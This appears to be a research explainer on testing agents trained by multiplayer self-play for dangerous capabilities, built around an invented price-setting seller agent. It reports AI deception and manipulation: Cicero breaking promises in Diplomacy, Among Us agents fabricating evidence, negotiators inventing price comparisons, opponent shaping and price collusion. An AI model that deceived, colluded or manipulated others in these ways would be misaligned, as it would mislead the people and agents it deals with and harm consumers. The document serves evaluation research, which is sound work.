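# Evaluating dangerous capabilities of agents trained in multiplayer environments

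## What multiplayer training is, and what counts as a dangerous capability

Multiplayer training trains an AI agent among other agents, so that its success depends partly on what they do. Researchers have used the method on board games and video games for decades, and some AI companies now apply it to language models that work in teams. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would cause serious harm, and evaluators try to run it before anyone deploys the system. Multiplayer training matters for these evaluations because an agent that trains among rivals and partners can get better at working out what they intend, misleading them, threatening them and gaining power over them, as well as at its task. Those skills may stay with the agent after training ends.

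Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and then observes the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. After some or all of its actions, the training environment returns a number, the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The goal of training is to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

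When several agents share an environment, agent 1's expected reward is still the same sum, but it depends on every agent's policy, so it is written J₁(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ) instead of J₁(π₁). A multiplayer environment is any training or test setting with this property, and a co-player is any other agent in it, whether partner or rival. If the co-players are also learning, agent 1's best policy keeps changing while agent 1 is looking for it, unlike the best policy for solving a maze.

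### Games with several learners

In a hypothetical market, two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or low price every round without seeing the other's choice. The table shows their profits in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A prices low** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A earns more in that round by pricing low, whatever B does (7 instead of 5 if B prices high, 3 instead of 1 if B prices low), and the same is true for B. So if both sellers consider only that round's profit, they both price low and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had priced high. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

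It is also a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both sellers prefer 5, 5 to 3, 3, but each would like to be the one who undercuts. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker for a fixed pot, every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. In a common-interest game, both players get the same payoff in every cell, so their only problem is finding the best cell together. Many real interactions are mixed-motive, which is why most of the problems arise in them. The buyers are not players in this game, so the table does not show what the 5, 5 outcome costs them.

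In most interesting games, each player also has information that the others don't. Suppose B's costs are so high that it would lose money at the low price. B's threat to answer any price cut with one of its own is then probably a bluff, but A can't see B's costs and has to infer them from B's past prices and from what B tells it. B now gains from A's mistakes. If the players could see everything, they would have much less to infer or lie about.

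The easiest way to supply the other players during training is self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes a simple version for racing, in which only one agent learns while its opponent stays fixed. When the learner stops improving, the new version replaces the opponent and the next iteration starts. The opponent therefore gets stronger as the learner does, and nobody has to build one by hand.

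The drawback is that the learner only ever plays against its own habits. Improvement may also go in circles, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes for multi-agent games generally. Version 10 can beat version 9, and version 9 can beat version 8, while version 8 still beats version 10, as in rock, paper, scissors. Training against a pool of co-players with different styles, skills and perhaps rewards guards against both problems but takes more resources. Many projects combine elements of the two approaches. The racing agents, for instance, began against a policy that had trained alone, and training stopped only when the learner could no longer improve against any of the top-ranked agents so far.

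### Language models as players

*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play in games from TD-Gammon, a 1995 backgammon program, to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which applied it to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II in 2019. Cicero then combined a language model with strategic reasoning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances.

The loop is much the same for a language model. As *Search Self-play* (2025) describes it, the model plays the different roles in a multi-agent system, the rules of the game turn the results into scores, and training updates the policy from those scores. A common update compares each attempt with the average of a group of similar attempts and makes the text of the better ones more likely. According to *SPADE*, training is harder than before because rewards are sparse, outputs are sequences of discrete symbols, and the environment is open-ended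 language. A model may write thousands of words before it learns whether it won, and the final score doesn't show which sentence mattered. Open-ended language also matters for safety, because a model that can send messages can make any promise or threat that words can express, whereas a StarCraft program can only make moves that the game allows.

Researchers use "self-play" for very different kinds of training, so finding the term in a model's training record doesn't settle much by itself. In some of the work that *SPADE* covers, one model both sets and solves problems, and it earns reward as the setter for problems that it solves only some of the time. This leaves little room for social cunning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes training on a two-player adversarial language game and on social deduction games. In social deduction games, some players hide their role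 and the rest try to identify them, so play consists mostly of deceiving and detecting deceit.

There is evidence that skills from such games carry over to other tasks. *MARSHAL* (2025) describes a system that trains language models by self-play in both cooperative and competitive games, and reports that the models got better at reasoning in general multi-agent systems. The games had only two players, and the gains were on reasoning tasks. The results don't show whether bluffing also carries over.

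It is harder to find out what AI companies do, and the public material mostly concerns teams with one agent in charge. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which an orchestrator plans a task, creates subagents during the work, gives each a role, a model, tools and instructions, and combines their results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed the published evidence up to May 2026 and judged Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public case of a company training this kind of coordination. The K2.5 announcement describes an orchestrator that learns and subagents that stay frozen, with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The reported figures for a later version, K2.6, are 300 and 4,000. Zhang notes that nobody outside the company has reproduced these figures. Zhang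 also found documents on how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding products that can run several agents side by side, work, but none that disclosed whether either company had trained its agents to coordinate.

In September 2026, two months after hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a series of interviews. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports him explaining that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown said this cooperation was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had trained alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

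Nearly all of this is common-interest training, and so are some academic methods. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) trains a root agent and helpers with identical weights together, using a single reward for the whole task. PYMNTS's *Researchers Train AI Agents to Share Complex Tasks* describes a method from Imperial College London and Ant Group that trains both the main agent and its subagents and scores each by its contribution to the final answer. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent has little reason to cheat a partner that shares its reward. It is less reassuring that the companies' accounts are short and self-written. Understanding AI raises a further worry that agents trained to collaborate will meet strangers on the open internet who might turn them against their own users.

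### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries or when somebody makes it try, while propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes much the same distinction, using the example of being able to deceive versus being inclined to.

A model that bluffs well at poker can choose bets that misrepresent its cards and judge when an opponent will believe them. Everyone at the table has agreed to play that way, so the bluffing doesn't show that the model will lie to its user about whether it has finished a task. The model may not even be able to lie well in conversation, because skill at deceptive betting may not carry over. But the bluffing does show that the model has one ingredient of deception, which it might use outside poker if a malicious user directed it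 to, if it were trained further, or if its incentives changed.

Capability and propensity call for different tests. To measure capability, an evaluator pushes the agent to do its worst, using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. This is called elicitation, and dangerous capability evaluations rely on it. To measure propensity, an evaluator puts the agent in a realistic situation and observes it without pushing. Elicitation is fair even to a well-behaved model, because good behaviour in an undemanding test is weak evidence of safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives two reasons for this. First, an agent may look cooperative because it is too poor a strategist to see what it could gain by defecting. Second, the propensities of current models come mainly from fine-tuning that makes them helpful and harmless, so they are probably not very informative about agents trained for other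 purposes, such as making money.

The relevant capabilities include persuasiveness, coerciveness (the effective use of threats or other coercion), deception and theory of mind, all of which are on the foundation's list of agent properties. The foundation does not claim that any of them is good or bad in itself. We should also include power, which is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes across many possible goals, given what the other agents do.

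Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from them, is hard to classify as a dangerous capability because its benefits and risks depend on the same kind of inference. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists better simulations of human behaviour among the benefits, and sophisticated deception, exploitation and secret collusion among the risks. Suppose a co-player wrongly believes a delivery will arrive on Friday. An agent has to recognise that false belief whether it wants to correct the mistake or profit from it. Evaluators therefore can't treat the inference as dangerous in itself, and training it away would probably make the agent worse at cooperating as well as at deceiving.

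Interactions among agents can also cause harm without deception. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, based on the agents' objectives and what people want from the system.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two purchasing agents for one shop both order the same stock.
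- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two sellers carry on a price war until both lose money.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The two sellers in the table settle on 5, 5 and the buyers pay for it.

Under this scheme, the same conduct can be a success or a failure, depending on whom the system is supposed to serve. Hammond and colleagues also stress that agents can be faithful to the people they act for and still end up in conflict if those people's interests diverge. The types describe what happens to a group, whereas a capability belongs to an agent, and the same capability can make some types of failure less likely and others more likely. Better theory of mind, for example, ought to reduce miscoordination but could easily make collusion simpler to arrange. Hammond and colleagues complain that today's AI systems are developed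 and tested in isolation, and they call for tests of dangerous capabilities such as manipulation and collusion in multi-agent settings.

### The seller agent

A single invented case will carry the numerical examples from here on. The seller agent is a language-model agent that an imaginary company has trained by self-play in a repeated market. The market has four sellers, and current or past copies of the same agent fill all four seats. In every round each seller can send private messages to any other seller, which the remaining two can't read. Then all four set a price, simulated buyers choose where to shop, and each seller receives its profit as its reward:

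rᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢ) × qᵢ(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Here pᵢ is seller i's price, cᵢ is its cost per unit, which the other sellers cannot see, and qᵢ is the number of units it sells, which depends on all four prices. Suppose the agent charges $10 for something that costs it $6 and sells 30 units, earning $120. If a rival cuts its price and 20 of those sales go elsewhere, the agent earns $40 even though its own behavior hasn't changed. The agent can therefore earn much more if it can predict or influence what the other three sellers do.

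The market is mixed-motive because all four sellers gain if prices stay high, but each also gains by undercutting the rest. The reward formula includes neither the messages nor the buyers' losses, so a true message and a false one earn the same reward if they lead to the same sales. The rules don't mention lying, threats or price-fixing, and self-play in such a market might teach the agent all of these or none of them.

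The company now wants to deploy the agent to set real prices, answer customers and negotiate with other firms' agents. The profit curve from its training shows only how well it did against copies of itself in a simulated market. Before deployment, an evaluator has to find out what the agent could do to other agents and to people outside the simulation.

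## What a multiplayer training game teaches, and how to predict it

Before running any test, the evaluator can use the rules of the seller agent's market to predict which skills it learned, by working out which ones would have raised its profit. The prediction may be wrong, because the agent may have failed to learn a profitable skill or may have picked up others from the human text it was trained on before self-play. But it narrows a long list of possible tests. Most of the skills to test depend on anticipating other players, so it makes sense to start by testing that ability.

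### When modelling a co-player pays

Matching pennies is one of the simplest examples. Two players simultaneously show a coin. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second player's result is the reverse. Suppose an agent plays as the first player against a series of co-players, half of whom show heads 80% of the time while the other half show tails 80% of the time.

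Against a co-player that favours heads, the agent should always show heads, which earns it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 a round. Always showing tails earns the same against the other kind. An agent that ignores the difference and shows heads with some fixed probability p earns 0.6 × (2p − 1) against the first kind and the negative of that against the second. Its average is therefore 0 for any p, so the whole 0.6 comes from telling the two kinds apart.

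The same comparison works for other games. Let θ stand for the kind of co-player and u(a, θ) for the agent's expected reward when it takes action a against that kind. The most that knowing θ can be worth is

E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

where E is the average over the co-players that the agent meets in training. In the first term the agent picks its action after learning θ, and in the second it picks before. For matching pennies this comes to 0.6 − 0. The difference is zero whenever one action is best against everybody. In a single round of the two-seller pricing game, for example, pricing low earned more whatever B did, so a seller that played only once would gain nothing by understanding B.

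The agent also has to find out θ early enough to use it. In the first round of matching pennies, it knows nothing about its co-player and earns 0 on average. After seeing one coin, it can guess the co-player's kind correctly 80% of the time and earn an average of 0.36 in the next round. If it follows the majority of the coins so far, its average rises to about 0.48 after three coins and 0.53 after five. The agent averages roughly 0.44 a round over ten rounds with the same co-player, but it earns nothing from modelling co-players if it plays only one round with each.

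An agent can do all this by counting coins, without attributing any beliefs or goals to the co-player, so a game can reward prediction without rewarding theory of mind. Counting isn't enough when the co-player's behaviour depends on something hidden that its past behaviour hasn't yet revealed. The seller agent has this problem with its rivals' hidden costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of its rivals would match a price cut and the other half can't afford to. A cut earns the agent an extra $40 a round against a rival that can't match it and loses $40 against one that can. Cutting against every rival gains nothing on average, whereas cutting only against those that can't match it gains an average of $20 a round across all rivals. But the agent can't identify those rivals by counting their past responses if they have never faced a cut.

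Bluffing benefits a rival that can't afford to follow, as in the earlier two-seller market. In self-play, the same policy plays both sides, so training rewards it for bluffing and for seeing through bluffs.

This has a limit, because if every high-cost seller claims to have low costs, the claim carries no information and the others should stop listening. Messages should end up being ignored in a two-player zero-sum game, since the listener loses whatever the sender gains from them. In a mixed-motive game, ignoring messages means missing some deals that would benefit both sides, and lies can keep working because those deals require trust. Mixed-motive games with messages are therefore probably better training for deception than purely competitive games.

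### When no model is needed

A player of matching pennies who shows heads at random half the time averages 0 against every co-player. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and matching pennies has only one. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the average result it would get if both sides played perfectly, even if it knows nothing about its co-player. In matching pennies, a player using this strategy can't be exploited, but it gives up the 0.6 it could have won from the biased co-players.

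Some strong poker programs work largely on this principle. They bluff often, at rates opponents can't exploit, without judging whether a particular opponent is gullible. So an agent's bluffing in a zero-sum game is weak evidence that it can work out what others are thinking.

Self-play doesn't always reach the equilibrium. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran pairs of ordinary learning agents through repeated matching pennies 50 times. The agents had a 0% chance of ending at the 50/50 equilibrium strategy when they could calculate exactly how to improve, and about a 13% chance when they had to estimate it from play. With exact calculation, their rewards also varied widely from run to run. The agents drifted into nearly predictable strategies that a co-player could exploit, which makes tracking a co-player rewarding again.

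The guarantee also fails if there are more than two players or if their interests partly agree. A seller that plays its part of an equilibrium can do badly if the other three players deviate from it or play a different one. The seller agent's market has four players whose interests partly agree, so this argument gives no reason to expect that the agent learned to ignore the others.

### Changing what a co-player learns

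So far we have treated the co-player as something to predict. If it is also learning, the agent can act to change what it learns, and not only what it does next. This is called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues built the idea into a learning rule called LOLA, named after their paper "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness".

Write θ¹ and θ² for the adjustable numbers inside the two players' policies (θ no longer means a kind of co-player), and V¹ and V² for their expected rewards. An ordinary learner treats its co-player as fixed and takes the step

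Δθ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

where ∇₁V¹ shows how V¹ responds to small changes in θ¹, and δ sets the size of the step. The co-player does the same with its own reward:

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

The agent's policy θ¹ appears in the co-player's formula, so the way the agent plays now affects what the co-player learns next. LOLA makes use of this by maximising V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the agent's reward after the co-player has taken its step. If the step is small, then approximately

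V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The last step is to put the co-player's formula in place of Δθ² and differentiate with respect to θ¹. Foerster and colleagues hold ∇₂V¹ fixed while doing so, which gives the LOLA rule:

Δθ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the ordinary learner's step. In the second term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much the agent gains if the co-player changes, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how much the agent's behaviour changes the co-player's learning.

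In an invented example from the seller agent's market, θ¹ measures how hard the agent retaliates against price cuts, and θ² measures how high one rival keeps its price. Retaliating one unit harder costs the agent $1 (∇₁V¹ = −1), so an ordinary learner would retaliate less. But each unit of retaliation also adds $2 to the rival's gain from each unit it raises its price (∇₁∇₂V² = 2), and each of those price units earns the agent $4 (∇₂V¹ = 4). With η = 0.5 and δ = 1, the rule gives −1 + 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 3. A LOLA agent would therefore retaliate harder, accepting the immediate loss because the rival learns to keep its price up, which later earns the agent more.

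Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, which is almost constant defection. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and in 81% of cases learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In a separate comparison, a LOLA learner playing against an ordinary one got −1.28, and the ordinary learner got −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners together, but the LOLA learner improved more.

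The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that learning to manipulate a co-player's learning often leads to cooperation, which may seem odd. In the seller agent's market this isn't reassuring, because cooperation among the sellers would be collusion.

LOLA itself is hard to use outside small games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists its main weaknesses: the agent has to know the co-player's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one learning step ahead. *COLA* (2022) adds that LOLA agents are "arrogant", because each assumes that its co-player is an ordinary learner that isn't shaping it in return. The basic version also requires access to the co-player's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested agents without this access in a coin-collecting game, where the cooperative choice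 is to take coins of one's own colour. Agents did this around 80% of the time with full access, but about 60% of the time when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

Later methods learn shaping by trial and error. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), one part of the agent plays the game and another adjusts how it plays. The adjusting part earns reward over many episodes, and the co-player keeps learning between them. M-FOS therefore needs no formula for the co-player's learning and can account for effects further in the future. A successor, SHAPER, does the same with a single network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

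Garcia Segura and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They fine-tuned two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, on repeated games with two actions per player. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes in its prompt and updated only every five episodes, so its reward covered several of its co-player's updates. They report that the shaper steered its co-player towards exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and the game of chicken, and towards coordination in cooperative games.

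This is good evidence that language models can learn opponent shaping from reward. It is weaker evidence about how likely they are to learn it by accident, because the experimenters timed the updates so that shaping would increase reward. The models also chose one-word actions and exchanged no messages.

For the seller agent, an evaluator should compare the period each reward covers with the period over which the co-players change. In ordinary self-play, weights change between episodes, so an agent whose reward ends with the episode gains nothing by influencing that change. But language models also adapt within an episode, because what they have read affects what they do next. If an episode lasts 100 rounds, an agent that starts a price war in round 5 can profit from how its rivals adapt over the other 95. The reward already reinforces that kind of shaping, without a special algorithm.

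### What earlier game-playing agents learned

Two systems that predate current language-model agents show how much can be predicted from a game's rules. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward while all of them were out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers earned reward when they could see any hider. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

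The hiders first learned to run away and then to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it over the walls, which the researchers had not anticipated. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

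An evaluator who read the rules could have predicted teamwork and efforts to deny the other side useful objects, but probably not box-riding. Lying was unlikely because the agents could not send messages. A hider that had lost many games to seekers using ramps could learn to lock the ramps without representing anyone's intentions, even though this looks like anticipating what a seeker intends to do.

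Diplomacy, by contrast, has nearly every feature that should favour deception. Seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in an anonymous online league. In 40 games against 82 people, it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

Cicero's language model, however, learned to talk from messages that people had written in online games, not from self-play. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning trained a separate model that chose moves without using dialogue, and that an "intent" connected the two. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose intended moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing. The language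 model then wrote messages to fit those moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan, and some that would have hurt Cicero's chances, such as those revealing an attack to its victim. The reward for winning therefore shaped Cicero's moves directly but affected its words only through the plan and the filters, so any skill it had at making promises came mostly from imitating people.

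Researchers dispute whether Cicero deceived anyone. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said they had designed it never to backstab intentionally. He said its messages matched its current plans, although it could change those plans later. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in a 2023 survey of AI deception, and cited games in which Cicero broke its promises. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, and then told England that France would defend it there.

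The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that doesn't require intent. Under it, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own and reasonably acts on it, and this benefits or could benefit the sender. A promise that Cicero meant to keep when it sent it would not count, even if Cicero broke it a turn later. The assurance to England would count if the plan with Germany was already in place. Lewis's defence therefore works for changes of mind, but it applies to the assurance to England only if Cicero's plan changed between the two messages.

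Switching off Cicero's filters, or giving its language model a different planner, could have changed what it told people without any retraining. An evaluator who tested the finished program would therefore learn little about what its parts could do in another arrangement.

### Language models that train on the conversation itself

More recent work applies reward directly to what a language model says. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of the social deduction game *Among Us* with four crewmates and one hidden imposter. The crewmates try to finish their tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, every player speaks twice, then they all vote on whom to eject.

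Before the discussion, and again after every message, the environment asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. This makes it possible to reward a message for its effect on the listeners' beliefs. Let Bₜ be the sum, over all living crewmates, of the probability that each assigns to the real imposter. A crewmate that speaks between two of these surveys earns

rₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ′

where t′ is the earlier survey. If a message raises two crewmates from 30% to 50% and leaves the others unchanged, the speaker earns 0.4. Imposters train with this reward reversed, so they gain by making the crewmates less sure of the truth. A separate training signal teaches crewmates to identify the imposter from what they have seen and heard, which Sarkar and colleagues call listening.

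Agents trained with the full method won twice as often as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. When crewmates and imposters then trained against each other over several rounds of self-play, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and to cite evidence, some of which they made up. This could be expected from the reward, which measured whether listeners moved towards the right suspect but not whether the evidence was true. A crewmate could earn it by lying in support of a correct accusation. The imposters learned to accuse crewmates and imitate how they talked, which sometimes worked. Sarkar and colleagues regard the crewmates' untruthfulness as potentially dangerous outside the game.

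The experiment also shows how a prediction from the rules can fail. Knowing who the imposter is helps crewmates win, but when Sarkar and colleagues took a model that could already identify imposters and trained it only on the game's own rewards, it quickly lost that ability and voted for everyone with equal probability. A crewmate can lose after voting correctly or win after voting wrongly, so the final result gives it little information about its judgement. The formula for the value of modelling measures how much an agent could gain, but the learning signal may not be clear enough for the agent to find that gain.

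Crewmates that all learned together went wrong in a different way. In some runs they learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. They won almost every game at first, but the strategy worked only if all the crewmates followed the convention and the imposter didn't know it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. The seller agent trained in a market full of its own copies, and we know of no similar safeguard in its training. It may have developed private conventions, perhaps including ones that keep prices high.

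*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the seller agent's intended job. It used a method called SocialRL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks, such as haggling over second-hand goods, dividing camping supplies and agreeing on a job contract. In each task the other party had private preferences or price limits. The model received a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, based on how good the outcome was for the person it represented.

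Training a separate copy of the model for each task raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619. This is about level with GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.1 (0.619), but below the newer GPT-5.5 (0.708). The largest gain was on a marketplace task, from 0.174 to 0.838.

The changes in behaviour are easiest to see in the second-hand sales. When an item was listed at $275 and the buyer's private target was $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and settled at $190. The untrained buyer mentioned its target price in 52.7% of its messages, which is a poor bargaining tactic. That share fell to 1.0% early in training, while the share of messages referring to other market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The environment contained no information about other market prices, so the model had invented some of these comparisons.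 Hua and colleagues describe this as a limitation.

The invented comparisons became more common before reinforcement learning, while the model was being trained to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning then made the buyer firmer, with lower opening offers, slower concessions and more talk of final offers. The reward depended only on the outcome and included no penalty for making things up. As with Cicero, an evaluator who wants to know where a skill came from has to examine each stage of training separately.

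Hua and colleagues tested theory of mind in a separate experiment without reinforcement learning. They trained the model to imitate GPT-5.2's reasoning about what the other party wanted and how it would react. The model's accuracy at predicting the other party's next action rose about 30 percentage points, from roughly 54%. Its average score on four tasks reached 0.546, compared with 0.500 from imitating the negotiation moves alone. Models that predicted actions better also tended to negotiate better, but accuracy at inferring preferences made little difference. So predicting the other party's actions probably helps negotiators, as the matching pennies argument suggests, but these results don't show that rewarding good deals teaches models to do it.

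### From the rules to a list of tests

The table below uses these arguments to make an initial list of capabilities to test. For each feature of the training game, the evaluator asks what an agent could gain from it and whether the reward could have taught the skill. In the table, resources are scarce when one player's use of them leaves less for the others, as with the ramps in hide-and-seek, so an agent can gain by controlling access. The table includes subagent roles because an orchestrator decides what its helpers know and do, and because a helper can gain by exaggerating its contribution if training scores it on that contribution.

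An agent can have a capability even if the game lacks the feature that would teach it, because a language model may have learned persuasion or deception from human text before it played the game. Evaluators should also expect some skills to carry over to settings that the game didn't include. The last column applies the table to the invented seller agent.

| Feature of the training game | What it can make profitable | Capabilities to test | Seller agent |
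|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden information** | Inferring what others know or want, and misrepresenting one's own position | Theory of mind, deception | Present: rivals' costs are private. Test whether it can infer them and bluff about its own. |
| **Private messages** | Telling different players different things, and making side deals | Persuasion, deception, collusion | Present: any two sellers can talk without the others. Test for conflicting promises and secret price agreements. |
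| **Repeated meetings** | Learning a co-player's habits, building a reputation, and punishing or rewarding past behaviour | Prediction of co-players, coercion, collusion | Present: the same four seats trade every round. Test whether it can use the threat of a price war to control a rival. |
| **Scarce resources** | Taking control of what others need | Gaining power over others | Partly present: sellers compete for buyers but can't block access to them. Test whether it will accept losses to weaken a rival. |
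| **Learning co-players** | Changing what others learn | Opponent shaping | Uncertain: this depends on episode length and on how far rivals adapt within an episode. Test it against co-players that learn. |
| **Subagent roles** | Directing helpers, controlling what they know, and exaggerating one's own contribution | Manipulation of helpers or orchestrators, misreporting | Absent: the market gives no prediction. Test this if the company will let the agent create or join a team. |

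## Choosing the other players and the setting for a test

The evaluator uses the list of capabilities to decide what to look for in the seller agent, but every test also needs other players and a market for them to trade in. The choice of players and market can change the result a great deal. An agent that looks harmless among copies of itself may take advantage of an unfamiliar player, and an agent that wins easily may only have faced weak opponents.

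### Why copies make poor test partners

An agent's reward depends on every player's policy, so the seller agent can earn different amounts with different trading partners. Researchers therefore have every agent play every other agent, which they call cross-play, and record the results in a table called a cross-play matrix.

Suppose the company trained the seller agent three times, with the same code but different random numbers, and the evaluator tests the resulting agents (A, B and C) in a simplified market with two sellers. The table shows the row agent's profit in dollars per round. All the figures are invented.

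| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 120 | 60 | 110 |
| **B** | 70 | 120 | 70 |
| **C** | 110 | 60 | 120 |

When A meets B, A earns $60 and B earns $70. On the diagonal, each agent plays a copy of itself. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual summary, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. If Xᵢⱼ is agent i's reward against agent j and there are m agents, then

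gap = (1/m) Σᵢ Xᵢᵢ − (1/(m(m − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Xᵢⱼ

Here the gap is 120 − 80 = 40. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on conventions that a stranger doesn't know. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate, such as driving on the right. It uses the cross-play matrix to find which agents share a convention. In the invented table, A and C probably share one and B has a different one.

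*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to show where such conventions come from. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but agents that trained separately match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one with a different value from the rest, but self-play teaches them to avoid it because it is worth less.

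Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Twelve agents trained by one self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when playing with each other. In one failing pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play its second. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports similar failures in a cooking game, where agents signalled by leaving an ingredient on a particular counter. With unfamiliar partners, some agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

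Testing the seller agent against copies of itself can make it look more dangerous than it is, because a threat in a private code works on a copy but means nothing to another firm's agent. It can also make the agent look safer than it is, because a copy has seen all its bluffs in training and an agent that hasn't may fall for them. The evaluator still has to test copies together if they will meet after deployment, for example because two competing shops both buy the agent.

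Testers can also use agents from other training runs, which take little extra work to obtain. Wolski and colleagues checked whether such agents can stand in for agents that other teams would build. They used Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, and varied its technical details to produce 22 versions. Eleven of these produced agents that learned the game well enough to use. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one method, and the method is designed to help agents work with unfamiliar partners.

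People are a harder test than agents from other training runs. Hu and colleagues' self-play Hanabi agent scored 20.99 with such agents, but only 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. An agent trained with Other-Play scored 15.75 with the same people. Some of the self-play agent's drop probably reflects the people's weaker play, but other runs of the same code clearly can't replace outsiders in a test.

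### Focal and background players

The seller agent's market has four seats, so even five kinds of seller can fill them in 70 combinations. Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer tests from DeepMind, offers a way to choose among them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) divides the players into focal players, which come from the population under test, and background players, which the evaluator supplies. The focal players can train in the game without limit, but never with the background players.

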